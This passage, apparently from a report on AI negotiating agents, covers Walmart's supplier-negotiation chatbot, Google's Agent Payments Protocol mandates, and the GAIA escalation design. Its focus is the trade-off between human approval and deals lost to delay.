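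The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers, compared with a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending covered, and the average saving rose to 3% in later use. DeWitt worked at Walmart, so these are close to being the company's own figures. They also predate the current generation of language models.

If the chatbot had stopped once to ask a manager who took two hours to reply, an 11-day negotiation would have lasted less than 1% longer. Most of these suppliers already did business with Walmart and had no reason to leave over a two-hour delay, so the probability S of their deals surviving a referral would have been close to 1.

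Referring suppliers to a manager might have helped with some of those who didn't agree. For example, one may have wanted payment after 30 days when the chatbot could offer no less than 35, and a manager might have accepted 30. The published results don't show how many suppliers came this close to a deal. With so little risk from delay, even a few extra deals could justify the manager's time, provided that suppliers didn't learn to hold out for a manager's offer.

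### Permission signed before the offer

An agent that buys from strangers must also prove to the seller and the bank that its user authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a standard way to do this. Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Bansal and colleagues. The protocol relies on digital signatures, which show who approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. Each signed document, which Google calls a "mandate", is proof of what the user has authorised.

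In the version that Google announced in September 2025, the procedure depends on whether the user is present. If she is, the merchant signs a list of the exact goods and their price, and she signs it before the agent pays. If she will be absent, she signs a statement of intent beforehand. For example, she might instruct the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $200 in total. The agent can then buy tickets that meet those conditions without asking her again. The bank and the card network also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

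When the user signs the cart herself, the purchase can't go through until she does, just as a referred offer can't be accepted until she answers. The cart includes an expiry time, so her software can show her how long she has without relying on the agent. With a statement of intent, she gives her answer before the offer exists, so the agent doesn't have to wait for her unless the merchant requires her to confirm the final cart.

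The signatures prove that the user gave permission, but not that the purchase is sensible. A signed instruction to buy a snowboard for less than $100 would also have authorised the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal. The user's limits can also become outdated. If she set a limit of $200 and the cheapest tickets cost $210, she gets none while she is away, even if she would have paid the extra $10. She might allow the agent to contact her about near misses, but popular tickets may sell out before she answers.

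### A design that pauses for approval

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes an agent that negotiates with other companies on a company's behalf and refers offers to a human. Zhao works for Alibaba.com, an online wholesale marketplace. The agent first collects basic facts, such as delivery dates and technical requirements, and may start bargaining only when it has enough of them, typically 70%. Before the agent sends a message, software checks whether the message would commit the company to anything or exceed the agent's authority.

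If the agent may discuss prices from $50,000 to $60,000 and the supplier asks for $62,000, the agent enters a state called ESCALATE. It records the problem, notifies the principal and pauses. The notice contains the latest messages, the facts still missing, the limit at risk and possible responses with the advantages of each. The principal can decide much faster with this notice than by reading the whole conversation.

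The list of required contents doesn't include when the offer expires, so a manager with six notices wouldn't know which to answer first unless the deadline happened to appear in one of the quoted messages. Another state, STALL, covers timeouts. For example, if the other side is silent for three days, the agent stops and schedules a follow-up. Zhao and Li give no such example for a manager who doesn't answer. Their formal rules treat ESCALATE as an end state, although in their examples the agent resumes once the human has decided. They leave rules for pausing and resuming to a later extension.

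In one of those examples, an agent recruiting a software developer may offer up to $100,000, but the candidate wants $105,000. The hiring manager can offer $100,000, ask an executive for a larger budget, or keep looking, which would delay the hire by two to four weeks. Asking the executive adds a second referral while the candidate waits and may be talking to other employers.

The design also requires many approvals. In Zhao and Li's opening scenario, an agent talks to 20 suppliers at once but may not agree to any price without permission. If the agent reached a price with all 20 on the same afternoon, and the manager spent 15 minutes on each, the last supplier would wait five hours. Until then, the agent could use only tentative phrases such as "subject to approval", not the firm promises that won buyers discounts on Mercari.

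GAIA is an untested design. Zhao and Li call their evaluation plan a "conceptual blueprint" and leave large-scale trials to future work. The plan would measure how often agents escalate, how many rounds the talks take and how satisfied the human is. It would also compare quick and slow counterparties. It would not measure how long the human takes to reply or how many offers lapse in the meantime.

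Published research doesn't seem to contain figures on deals lost to delay for any agent in live use, though companies that run these agents may have them in their records. Researchers rarely produce such figures, partly because, as Pan and colleagues note, tests of agents that deal with other agents often leave the user out entirely. A company that built a system like GAIA could collect them with little effort. The design already records the time of every escalation and approval, so the company would only have to add each offer's deadline and whether the other side still honoured the offer when the answer arrived.
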